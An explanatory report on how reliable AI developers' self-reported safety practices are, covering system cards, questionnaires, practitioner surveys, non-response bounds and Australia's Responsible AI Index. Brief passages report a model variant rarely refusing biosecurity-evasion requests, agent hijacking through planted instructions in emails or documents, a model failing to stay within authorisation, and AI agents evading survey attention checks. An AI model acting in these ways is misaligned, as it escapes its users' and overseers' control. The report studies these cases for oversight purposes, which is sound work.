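# How much self-reported safety practices tell us about what AI developers do

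## Self-reports, the records that can check them, and how to weigh an answer

A self-report is a person's or organisation's account of their own practices. In AI safety, self-reports include an engineer's answer to an anonymous survey, a company's reply to a questionnaire, and the long report that a company publishes alongside a new model. Researchers, regulators and journalists depend heavily on these accounts because companies develop AI mostly out of public view. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, acknowledges that the Institute cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

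A self-report can sometimes be checked against behavioural evidence, meaning a record of conduct that does not rest on the actor's own summary. It matters whose conduct is being reported, because "AI developers" can mean practitioners, who build, test or manage AI systems, or companies, in particular the frontier developers that train the most capable general models. A practitioner who answers a survey usually does so anonymously and may know only one team's work. A company answers publicly for the work of hundreds or thousands of people and has a reputation to protect.

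### One question and where to look for the answer

Suppose someone wants to know whether a company tests its models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human guidance or giving real help to a person making a biological weapon.

The company's own publications are the easiest place to start. A frontier developer normally publishes a system card with a new model, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as a description of an AI system's properties and risk profile. Many people still call much the same document a model card, an older name. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on the model's biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and gives the evaluations OpenAI used for each. A reader who trusts OpenAI can therefore learn from the card how capable the model is in these three areas of danger.

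A safety framework sets out a company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, frameworks usually include conditions for halting deployment and an intention to run tests in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. These are promises, so a framework does not show whether anyone ran the tests.

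Outsiders can also ask a company directly. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to nine companies. One question was whether the company had commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said yes and named testers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said no. A questionnaire can cover matters that a company would leave out of its own documents, but the company can ignore it, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply.

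Practitioners' survey answers are a third kind of self-report. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and their work on the fairness, transparency, privacy or safety of AI. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies and surveys in 28. Only three papers reported contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes people at work. Most of what scholars know about practitioners' conduct therefore comes from practitioners' own accounts.

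For biology, readers can check OpenAI's account of its testing against an outside report. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that the biosecurity group got access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and that OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The testers found that an early variant, which lacked the outer layer of classifiers that OpenAI uses as a safeguard, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. After they reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. This is good evidence that testing took place before release and led to a change, but it covers only biology and depended on access that OpenAI chose to give.

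### What the records leave out

SecureBio's work comes close to an audit, in which an outside party with access to evidence examines a claim or practice. Audits are one of four kinds of behavioural evidence about AI developers, along with leaked or disclosed documents, repository artifacts and incident records.

An auditor can miss whatever the company withholds, and may be less thorough when the company is paying. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed SecureBio among testers with no governance ties to the company, but not among those with no financial ties. Access also varies widely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives a scale of what companies might disclose about their internal tests, from yes-or-no attestations up to full transcripts, which an evaluator can check for faulty methods or misleading results.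 An evaluator who receives only the attestations still relies on the company's self-report. Companies do have a reason to withhold transcripts, since some could reveal hazardous information.

Leaked or disclosed documents, such as contracts and internal messages, are useful because most were not written for outside critics. But whoever released them chose which ones to include, and readers can mistake a draft or an old policy for the current one.

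Repository artifacts are the test files, change histories, model files and documentation that software work leaves in a code repository. They omit anything a developer does in private, as do counts of public disclosures. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. It could match a published safety result to the specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have tested many of the other models privately.

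Incident records (reports of accidents, break-ins and misuse) include only failures that somebody noticed and chose to report, so a company with few recorded incidents may be careful or may not notice its failures.

### How an answer can be wrong

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent, or the respondent's employer, look good. Deliberate flattery is its most obvious form, but some respondents have persuaded themselves that their answers are true. The temptation is presumably greatest where nobody can check. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that xAI, in reply to an earlier questionnaire, said it had commissioned outside safety testing but did not name the testers. The answer may well have been true, but a false one would have looked the same and carried little risk of exposure.

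Respondents also make honest mistakes, because they misremember or never knew the answer. Even senior people may not know. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked in 2026 about the company's possible role in a military strike, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. A survey respondent in the same position may choose the answer that seems most likely instead of admitting that they don't know.

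Truthful answers to an ambiguous question can still mislead the reader. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) separates tests of a model's dangerous capabilities before the company adds safeguards from tests of whether the safeguards work. A company that ran only one kind could truthfully say that it tests for dangerous capabilities. "Before release" is also ambiguous, because it can mean before the public gets access or before staff do. OpenAI's external safety tests came before public release, but the company told the Institute that they finished after broad internal deployment, which the questionnaire defines as many teams having access for normal use.

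The Institute also asked whether companies had released the same version of their latest flagship model that went through the final round of safety evaluations. Google DeepMind's answer shows how much a ticked option can leave out. The company ticked the option for having modified the model further and described every change in its documentation. Its comment said that the changes were very minor and that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. The comment pointed instead to the fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, which the company considered its last new flagship for this purpose. The Institute's grading sheet on biological and chemical risk reproduces the ticked option without the comment. Z.ai ticked a plain "yes" to the same question, which looks better than Google DeepMind's ticked option but tells readers less than its full answer, since Z.ai has no published safety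 framework and the grading sheet contains no details of its evaluations.

An answer can also describe a developer's policy accurately but not its practice. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it committed to placing each new model in a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories, including loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for three later releases gave no tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, regards this as a breach of the law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, remained the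 foundation of its approach.

OpenAI did address loss of control, despite the missing tiers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers one of the three releases, has chapters on alignment (whether the model keeps to its intended aims) and on how well people can monitor it, with outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Whether the company broke the law is an open question. But anyone who consulted only the framework in June would have concluded that OpenAI assigns loss-of-control tiers.

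Finally, the overall picture can be wrong even if every answer is true, because of who answered. Non-response biases a result when those who don't reply differ from those who do. The five companies that returned the 2026 questionnaire also received the five highest of the nine overall grades. This is partly circular, because the panel grades participation itself and the replies give it more evidence to credit. Even so, an average of the five replies would describe the better-graded part of the industry rather than the whole.

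### Knowing, approving and doing

Many questions about safety are about awareness, knowledge or attitude rather than practice. Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists, matters and is relevant to the organisation. Knowledge means the skills and training to act on the issues. Attitude is how much people value the principles when they compete with other priorities, such as speed to market or accuracy. Practice is what people do. An engineer may have heard of dangerous-capability tests, know how to run one and think a launch should wait for the results, yet never have run one.

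The awareness-practice gap is the difference between knowing or endorsing a practice and carrying it out. The studies in the review suggest that practitioners' awareness has grown considerably since 2019, but that those who recognise the values in principle do not always prioritise them in daily work, often for organisational reasons. So a survey in which nearly everyone agrees that safety testing is important measures their attitudes and does not show how often they test.

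Organisations can show a similar gap through symbolic compliance, which means adopting policies, roles or documents that satisfy a rule on paper without changing what people do. Deng and colleagues describe this, though not under that name, in a small number of studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination law already applies. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing (checking whether a system treats social groups differently). They rarely gave it systematic support or staff with the necessary expertise, and the testing stayed largely improvised. A manager in such a firm who says "we require fairness testing" and an employee who says "we don't really do it" are both right.

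### What a "yes" is worth

How much should a "yes" change anyone's mind? Three quantities settle it. The base rate, p, is the share of developers who follow the practice. The true positive rate, s, is the share of those who follow it who say that they do. The false positive rate, f, is the share of those who do not follow it but say that they do. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a developer who says "yes" is telling the truth:

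P(does it | says yes) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The top line counts the developers who follow the practice and say so. The bottom line counts everyone who says "yes", truthfully or not.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 teams test their models for dangerous abilities (p = 0.3). Of those 300, 95% say so (s = 0.95), which gives 285 true "yes" answers and 15 mistaken "no" answers. Of the 700 teams that do not test, 60% claim to (f = 0.6), which gives 420 false "yes" answers and 280 true "no" answers. Of the 705 teams that say "yes", 285 test, so a "yes" raises the probability that a team tests from 30% to about 40%. Of the 295 that say "no", 15 test, so a "no" lowers the probability from 30% to about 5%.

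If only 10% of the non-testing teams claim to test (f = 0.1), the false "yes" answers fall to 70. A team that answers "yes" then has about an 80% chance of being one that tests, although nothing about the honest teams has changed.

Equivalently, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the developer follows the practice by s/f. This factor is about 1.6 when f is 0.6, and 9.5 when f is 0.1. When f equals s, the factor is 1 and the answer provides no information.

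A survey's answers alone are not enough to estimate f. In the first version of the example, 70.5% of teams say "yes", and a press release would presumably report that seven in ten teams test their models. If q is the observed share of "yes" answers, then p = (q − f) / (s − f). When s is 0.95 and q is 70.5%, the true rate p is 30% if f is 0.6, 46% if f is 0.5, and 71% if f is 0.1. A larger sample would give a more precise q but would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from not knowing f.

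An admission can be informative where an assurance is not. Few developers who commission outside testing have any motive to deny it, so Z.ai's "no" on that point deserves more confidence than an unsupported "yes" would. This difference weakens when the respondent does not know the answer, and it can disappear when the admission is itself flattering. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped a release because the model did not quite meet the company's bar for staying within scope and authorisation. The admission that the model fell short is believable, but the same sentence also contains an assurance that OpenAI has a bar and holds its releases to it.

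A lack of published test results can be weighed with the same arithmetic as a "no", using different numbers. If developers that test usually publish, finding no published result counts heavily against a company having tested. If most of them keep their results private, as the Chinese companies may, it counts for little. The same self-report can also appear in two places. When the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic about outside testing, the company referred it to Anthropic's own system cards for the details. Multiplying the odds once for the reply and again for the cards would count one self-report twice.

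The value of f varies, and it is probably lower when the question is specific and a false answer would be easy to expose, which is a reason to ask for the names of testers and the dates of tests. Estimating f requires identifying developers who do not follow a practice, by some means other than asking them, and then counting how many claim that they do. Such comparisons are scarce, partly because developers often make no claim to compare. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, left space for the developer's own results beside its own in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM 5.2 model. One set of tests measured how often hijacking attacks succeeded, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document to take over an AI agent. Z.ai had reported no results for that kind of test.

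## Surveys and interviews of AI practitioners: who is asked and who answers

What we can learn about practitioners' safety work from surveys and interviews depends on who takes part. Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies is useful here because they recorded how each study gathered its evidence and from whom.

The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in four computer science databases. They also searched broader collections such as Web of Science and PubMed, where they read only the first 300 results for each query, and then followed citations until they found no new papers. They accepted peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that concerned AI work in industry and used a method with human participants, such as interviews or workshops. Requiring human participants excluded studies that examined only records, such as code repositories,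 which partly explains why practitioners' own accounts dominate the collection.

The 106 interview studies had an average of 27 participants, and the 28 surveys had an average of 201. Survey sizes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 354. A few surveys with as many as 1,000 respondents apparently raise the average, and the typical survey is probably much smaller. Twenty-six papers used workshops, usually with about a dozen people. Three papers used contextual inquiry, and two used controlled experiments.

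Only nine papers included participants from Asia. How far participants from the United States dominate is less clear, because the review gives conflicting figures. It reports in one place that 130 of the 161 papers (about 80%) included them, and in another that 38% of studies recruited in the United States. Neither figure is safe to quote until someone recounts the papers.

Coverage of frontier developers is also thin. Most of the studies concern predictive or traditional machine learning rather than generative AI, and the reviewers name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. They consider it unclear whether findings about documentation, accountability and expertise apply to developing large generative models.

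About a fifth of the papers have an author who works in industry, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Industry authors can reach colleagues whom outsiders cannot, but their employers have an interest in the field's reputation.

### How practitioners come to be asked

AI practitioners have no register and no common job title, so researchers decide for themselves who counts. Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, counted anyone on a team that develops products or services involving AI. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied people in product management who used generative AI at work, even if they only used a chatbot. Without a list of practitioners, researchers can't draw a random sample or say what share of practitioners they missed. They are probably most likely to miss people who don't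 think of themselves as AI specialists, such as a programmer who has added a purchased model to an accounting package. If specialists follow formal procedures more often than other practitioners, surveys will overstate how common those procedures are.

Many researchers recruit through people they know. Baldassarre and colleagues emailed their contacts, asked them to pass the invitation on, and deliberately did not circulate their survey widely online. Participants needed some knowledge of the principles of trustworthy AI or experience applying them. This gave the study 34 people who could talk sensibly about what practitioners need, which was its purpose. However, the entry requirement would inflate any estimate of how many practitioners know the principles. Contacts of contacts also tend to work in similar places, so their answers provide less information than those of the same number of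 strangers would.

Surveys that rely on volunteers can be biased because people who care about a subject are more willing to spend time on it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 practitioners about stakeholder involvement, which means consulting the people who have an interest in a system. They used that term when recruiting, and they warn that their sample may lean towards people interested in it. Only 4% of respondents said that they had involved the general public, although 28% said that their system affected it. If the sample does lean that way, practitioners as a whole probably consult the public even less. The same bias would have made a high figure much less convincing.

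Studies of volunteers may exaggerate both how much practitioners do and how little their employers help them. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. That may well be true, but someone who cares enough about safety to discuss it for an hour is probably quicker than their colleagues to find management's support inadequate.

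Employers can influence who gets asked. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers, and a large technology company sent the call for participants to its employees and partners. The researchers promised that the company would not see the data, which makes it easier for participants to speak freely but does not change who was invited. A company with poor practices has less reason to help researchers recruit, so recruitment through employers probably makes the industry look better than it is.

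Confidentiality agreements keep some practitioners out of a sample and limit what others say. An engineer who may not discuss an unreleased model can decline an interview or describe only what the company has already published. This hides both failures and unpublished safety work, so the net bias could favor the company or count against it. Researchers' promises of anonymity also make answers harder to check. Baldassarre and colleagues removed identifying details about participants' companies, so readers cannot compare an answer with the company's records.

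### Paid panels and AI-generated answers

Researchers can recruit people quickly through online panels, which pay people to take part in research, without going through employers or personal networks. All 303 people in Smith and colleagues' survey came from the panel Prolific, as did 99 of the 130 in Kallina and colleagues' survey. Prolific offered no filter for AI practitioners, so Kallina and colleagues selected people with related skills, such as coding or interface design, and then asked about their experience with AI.

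Such screening relies on honest answers from people who get paid only if they qualify. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people exchange advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering worker identification numbers for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another source of paid respondents. Even honest panel members may not be the people a reader expects. Everyone in Smith and colleagues' survey had given product management as their field, but only 49% described their role as product manager, while 24% worked in product marketing. Just 20% worked in information technology.

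False or careless respondents distort estimates of rare practices the most. Suppose 15 of the 303 respondents had lied about their jobs and ticked every practice on the list. They would make up about a tenth of the 142 people who reported protecting data privacy, but more than a third of the 43 who reported adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave.

Some survey respondents may also be AI agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that gave itself a consistent age, income and education and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying undetected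 on a panel that tracks accounts and devices over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but their objection is sound, because Westwood tested what an agent can do and didn't measure how many agents are taking surveys.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents answering surveys on seven platforms. They tried 12 detection tests on people who took the survey in person, and kept five that humans rarely failed and commercial AI agents often failed. At least one of the five was failed by 2.4% of the in-person group, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of the failures may come from humans who pasted in text. Mechanical Turk respondents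 rated the use of AI to complete surveys as more ethical than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the suspect answers.

Help from a chatbot is harder to detect. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records and found AI assistance in 1% of 712,930 submissions. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies and among heavier ChatGPT users. The rate may well be higher than average in surveys of AI practitioners, since these are often long (the median respondent took 22 minutes to answer Kallina and colleagues' questions) and their respondents probably use chatbots a lot. The rate also varies by platform. In a series of small surveys, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu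 and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

The closest case to a survey about safety practices comes from software engineering. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) reproduces respondents' answers about a specific time they had used an AI tool at work. Three respondents began with almost the same sentence, about being asked to improve or automate the processing of tables stored as CSV files. An analyst who took these answers at face value would count them as three independent experiences.

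AI-generated answers to a survey about safety would probably make developers' practices look better than they are. Westwood's agent never endorsed two items on a scale that measures a desire for chaos, and he thinks this likely reflects the underlying model's training against socially undesirable statements. A model with that tendency seems more likely to answer yes than no when asked whether the team it claims to work on tests for bias.

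### One survey, several headlines

Smith and colleagues gave their respondents a list of eight responsible AI practices and asked them to tick all that applied.

| Practice | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Building transparency, for example through documentation | 30.7% |
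| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 14.2% |
| None of these | 19.8% |

About 80% of respondents reported at least one practice. A journalist could accurately write that four in five people in product management take steps to use AI responsibly, or that six in seven do no adversarial testing. The first figure depends heavily on the length of the list, because adding an item can raise the share who tick at least one but not lower it. Someone who has only taken a training course also counts the same as someone who runs audits. All eight items concern things people do, so the differences in how often people report them are separate from the gap between awareness and practice.

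The 14.2% figure is more relevant for dangerous capabilities, but it is not the rate among teams that build AI systems, because the survey was also open to people who only used generative AI in their daily work. Many of them may have had no system of their own to attack. It would be better to first identify who was responsible for a system and then ask only those people whether anyone had tested it.

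In the survey, the odds of reporting adversarial testing were about 14 times as high among respondents who said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. A policy may well encourage testing. But the same person gave both answers, and a respondent who wants the employer to look good has a reason to report both, which would produce a correlation even if policies had no effect.

### The people who did not answer

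Non-response can leave a result wide open even if every answer is honest. Let r be the response rate and q the share of respondents who say "yes". Let u be the share of non-respondents who would truthfully have said "yes". The true share among everyone the researchers asked is then:

true share = rq + (1 − r)u

The survey contains no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the bounds:

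rq ≤ true share ≤ rq + 1 − r

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 practitioners whether their team tests models for dangerous abilities. Only 200 reply, and 160 of them say "yes". If none of the other 800 work on teams that test, the true share is 16%. If all of them do, it is 96%. The conventional margin of error on 200 replies is about 5.5 percentage points, but it accounts only for random sampling error. Asking 100,000 people would shrink that margin, but the range would still be 16% to 96% unless a larger proportion replied. If some of the "yes" answers are false, the lower end of the range falls below 16%.

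*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) reanalyzes a more extreme case, a presidential poll with a response rate of 1.4%. The conventional estimate for Donald Trump was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about the people who did not respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

The formula applies to companies too. Of the nine that received the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, four reported outside testing and four did not reply, so between four and eight used it, if the answers were honest.

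### What narrows the range

The most direct remedy is to go back to people who did not answer. In the example above, the researchers could pick 100 of the 800 non-respondents at random and try again with phone calls, a shorter questionnaire or more money. Suppose 60 reply and 30 of them say "yes". By the same formula, the share of non-respondents whose teams test lies between 30% and 70%, and the true share among all 1,000 practitioners lies between 40% and 72%. This narrows the range from 80 points to 32, although sampling error in a group of 100 adds several points at each end.

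Researchers can also narrow the range by making assumptions about non-respondents, which takes less work but gives a less secure result. For the presidential poll, assuming that between 30% and 70% of non-respondents supported Trump cuts the margin from 49.3 points to 19.7. Practitioner surveys could use a more modest assumption, that people who ignore a survey about safety are no more likely to test than people who answer it. The true share in the example then cannot exceed 80%. This assumption is plausible because people interested in the topic are more likely to respond, but it leaves the lower end of the range at 16%.

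Researchers can calculate r if they have a list of the population, such as a company's staff directory. They cannot calculate it for practitioners in general from an advertisement on a panel, since most practitioners never see the advertisement. A list also lets researchers see who did not reply. If it records each person's employer, for instance, they can check whether staff at small companies replied less often.

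Weighting adjusts for under-represented groups. If people at startups make up half the list but only a quarter of the replies, each of their replies counts twice, and everyone else's counts two-thirds. This could matter a good deal, because Deng and colleagues report that startups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI work. But weighting narrows the range of plausible estimates only if we assume that the startup staff who replied resemble those who did not. If the replies came mainly from startups with a safety specialist, weighting would give extra influence to an unusual group and could make the estimate worse.

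### What small interview studies show well

An interview study can be good at discovering that a practice exists even if it is nearly useless for measuring how common the practice is. If a problem affects one practitioner in ten, a random sample of 27 has a 94% chance of including at least one person who has met it. But if a problem affects about half of practitioners, a sample of that size can estimate its share only to within about 19 percentage points either way. Real samples are not random, so both figures are less reliable.

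Interviewees can also explain how a practice fails. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that there were so many teams and so much bureaucracy before a launch that he trusted his colleagues to have approved a tool as responsible. A manager in that position could honestly report in a survey that a review had taken place when it had not. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees described pressure to come back from consultations with the answers management wanted, but in a survey those consultations would count as stakeholder involvement.

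Asking the same people again is a good way to study change. Deng and colleagues describe a study by Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Other evidence for growing awareness comes from comparing separate samples. In 2024, Oldfield and colleagues found that a larger share of their respondents considered fairness important than in a survey Holstein and colleagues published in 2019. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledged that the two surveys differed in sampling and design, so some of the increase may reflect a change in who answered.

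## Australia's Responsible AI Index: agreeing with a practice and carrying it out

In the Australian Responsible AI Index, one manager from each organisation answers general questions about how responsibly it uses AI and specific questions about what it has done. The general answers are much more favourable. Because each manager answers on behalf of an organisation, the evidence falls somewhere between a practitioner survey and a company's official account.

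### How the index works

Fifth Quadrant, an Australian research company, has run the index since 2021 and owns it jointly with Catriona Wallace, who had the original idea. The insurer IAG and the telecommunications company Telstra were partners in the first edition, according to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*. The Australian government's industry department now sponsors the index through its National AI Centre. Fifth Quadrant also offers organisations help with responsible AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that organisations need such help.

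Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) and *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) each used a 15-minute online survey. The first was completed by 413 people and the second by 418. Both samples came from an online panel of business people. Respondents had to have a major say in AI strategy at an organisation with at least 20 employees that was using or introducing AI.

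Most of these organisations use AI that somebody else developed. In 2025, 67% of respondents said their organisation used systems from outside vendors, 34% said it developed its own, and 18% said it paid a contractor to build them. The organisations work in fields such as health, construction and retail, and few if any are likely to train frontier models. The index's percentages therefore can't be applied to frontier developers, although a question's wording may well affect their answers in a similar way.

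The list had 38 practices in 2024 and 45 in 2025, when Fifth Quadrant aligned it with the government's new Voluntary AI Safety Standard. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has implemented, one for each it plans to implement and none for the rest. Fifth Quadrant groups the practices under five headings, such as fairness and transparency, rescales the points under each heading to a maximum of 20, and adds them up for a score out of 100. The average score was 44 in 2024 and 43 in 2025.

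Because plans earn half marks, an organisation that had carried out none of the practices but planned to adopt them all would score 50, which would put it in "Implementing", the second-highest of the index's four groups. The percentages published in 2024 imply that about 11 of the 44 points came from plans. A simple count is easier to interpret, and Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) gives the average as 12 of the 38 practices.

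### The gaps in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 respondents said how far they agreed with eight statements based on the Australian government's AI Ethics Principles. Fifth Quadrant compared the share who agreed with each statement with the share who had implemented a related practice. On average, 78% agreed and 29% had implemented the practice, a difference that Fifth Quadrant called a "say-do" gap. In 2025 the averages for the same eight comparisons were about 80% and 29%.

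| Statement (shortened) | Agreed, 2024 | Agreed, 2025 | Related practice (shortened) | Done, 2024 | Done, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits of our AI outweigh the costs | 77% | 78% | Assessed the AI's impact on people and the environment | 26% | 30% |
| Our AI is human-centred | 82% | 79% | Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 22% | 25% |
| We have robust processes to minimise unfair treatment | 69% | 76% | Selected suitable fairness metrics | 35% | 34% |
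| Our AI complies with privacy and security regulations | 84% | 84% | Reported security vulnerabilities | 31% | 28% |
| Our AI is safe and does not deceive people | 82% | 84% | Conducted safety risk assessments | 37% | 33% |
| We can show and explain how algorithms work | 76% | 76% | Reported publicly on the AI's limits and proper uses | 29% | 25% |
| We have a timely process for challenging our AI | 73% | 80% | Set up recourse for members of the public harmed by AI | 30% | 30% |
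| Our leaders are accountable for our AI's impact | 79% | 81% | Established clear roles with responsibility for AI | 27% | 25% |

The 2025 report instead compares respondents' ratings of their organisation's performance with the practices it had implemented. Respondents rated 13 areas from 0 to 10, and Fifth Quadrant labelled ratings of 8 or more "high confidence", although the question did not mention confidence. On human oversight, 58% gave their organisation at least 8 for having effective ways for people to control AI systems or intervene when they go wrong, but only 23% had implemented specific oversight measures suited to AI that learns or acts autonomously. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) calls this "confidence-implementation gap" the year's most significant discovery.

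### Different questions set different thresholds

Both sides of each comparison are self-reports from the same people. The gaps show that people answer general and specific questions differently, but nobody observed what the organisations did. The answers may not conflict, because a general statement can require less than the specific practice it is compared with. For example, a company can obey privacy law without having found any security vulnerabilities to report, and a chief executive can be accountable for AI without anyone having a designated role.

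The size of a gap also depends on which practice Fifth Quadrant picked. The 2025 list includes a closer match for human oversight: mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions. 37% of respondents had these, so using this practice instead shrinks the gap from 35 points to 21. Checking AI outputs, a still simpler safeguard, seems to be more common. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that in Fifth Quadrant's separate survey of small and medium businesses, about half of those using AI checked its outputs before they affected customers.

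One of the published gaps appears to be an arithmetic error. Fifth Quadrant reports a gap of 33 points for testing and monitoring, the second largest. But 54% of respondents rated themselves highly on testing and 34% had done it regularly, a gap of 20 points. For monitoring, the figures were 56% and 31%, a gap of 25 points.

Still, all 38 practices averaged about 31% in 2024, so Fifth Quadrant did not create that year's gap by choosing unusually rare ones. In 2025, 80% of respondents agreed that they had a timely process for contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge an AI system's decisions, and 57% rated their performance at 8 or more. But only 36% said they had developed a formal process. At least 44% therefore agreed that they had a process without reporting a formal one, which different thresholds can't easily explain.

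Some of these organisations may have had an informal process, such as an email address for complaints, in which case both answers are true. If informal processes don't count and the specific answers are right, at least 44 of every 64 organisations without a formal process claimed to have one, a false positive rate of at least 69%. Agreement would then multiply the odds that an organisation has a formal process by less than 1.5.

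The gap between agreement and implementation is widest in the lowest-scoring group, "Emerging" organisations, which had implemented four or five practices on average. In this group, 69% agreed that they had a timely process for challenges, but no single practice on the list had been implemented by more than 19%.

### Why the specific answers are probably closer, and may still be too high

Reporting a human rights assessment leaves less room for interpretation than agreeing that one's AI is "human-centred", because the respondent has to believe that an assessment took place, and a colleague could ask to see it. People also tend to agree with survey statements whatever the subject, and this tendency affects checklists less.

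General self-ratings also distinguish poorly between organisations. Respondents in the Emerging group rated their organisation's capability to build a responsible AI system at 6.5 out of 10 on average. Respondents in the highest-scoring group rated theirs at 8.0, although their organisations had implemented 32 or 33 practices, about seven times as many as the Emerging group.

Some of the specific answers may be too low, since a busy executive working through 45 items may leave a few boxes unticked, but others seem too high. In 2025, 49% of respondents said they had kept comprehensive documentation of the AI development process, including model architecture and training procedures. Organisations that developed their own systems or commissioned them made up at most 52% of the sample, so the 49% would be right only if nearly all of them had such documentation. It seems more likely that some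 respondents ticked the item for systems they had bought, perhaps because they had a manual from the vendor.

Executives may also know that a procedure exists without knowing whether staff follow it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions and interviewing staff at a technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had produced templates, workflows and training for responsible AI. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team completed its assessment templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. An executive there could tick "conducted impact assessments" in good faith, so a survey of executives would probably have missed both cases. The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers did not see most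 of its daily development work.

Some of the practices leave public evidence that outsiders could check. A quarter of respondents in 2025 said they had reported publicly on their AI's limits and proper uses, so Fifth Quadrant could have asked them for a link. Researchers have made a similar check on Australian government bodies, which since February 2025 have had to publish statements about how they use AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many departments and agencies whose statements were hard to find or uninformative. Where a practice leaves no public evidence, indirect questioning can at least reduce respondents' motive to make themselves look good.

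### Results from the self-assessment tool

Fifth Quadrant launched an online version of the index alongside the 2025 report, so that any organisation could score itself and receive tailored advice. Nearly 250 did so, and their average score was 44. Fifth Quadrant argues in *Most Australian AI has no safety net* that 44 fairly reflects the national picture because it is close to the panel's 43.

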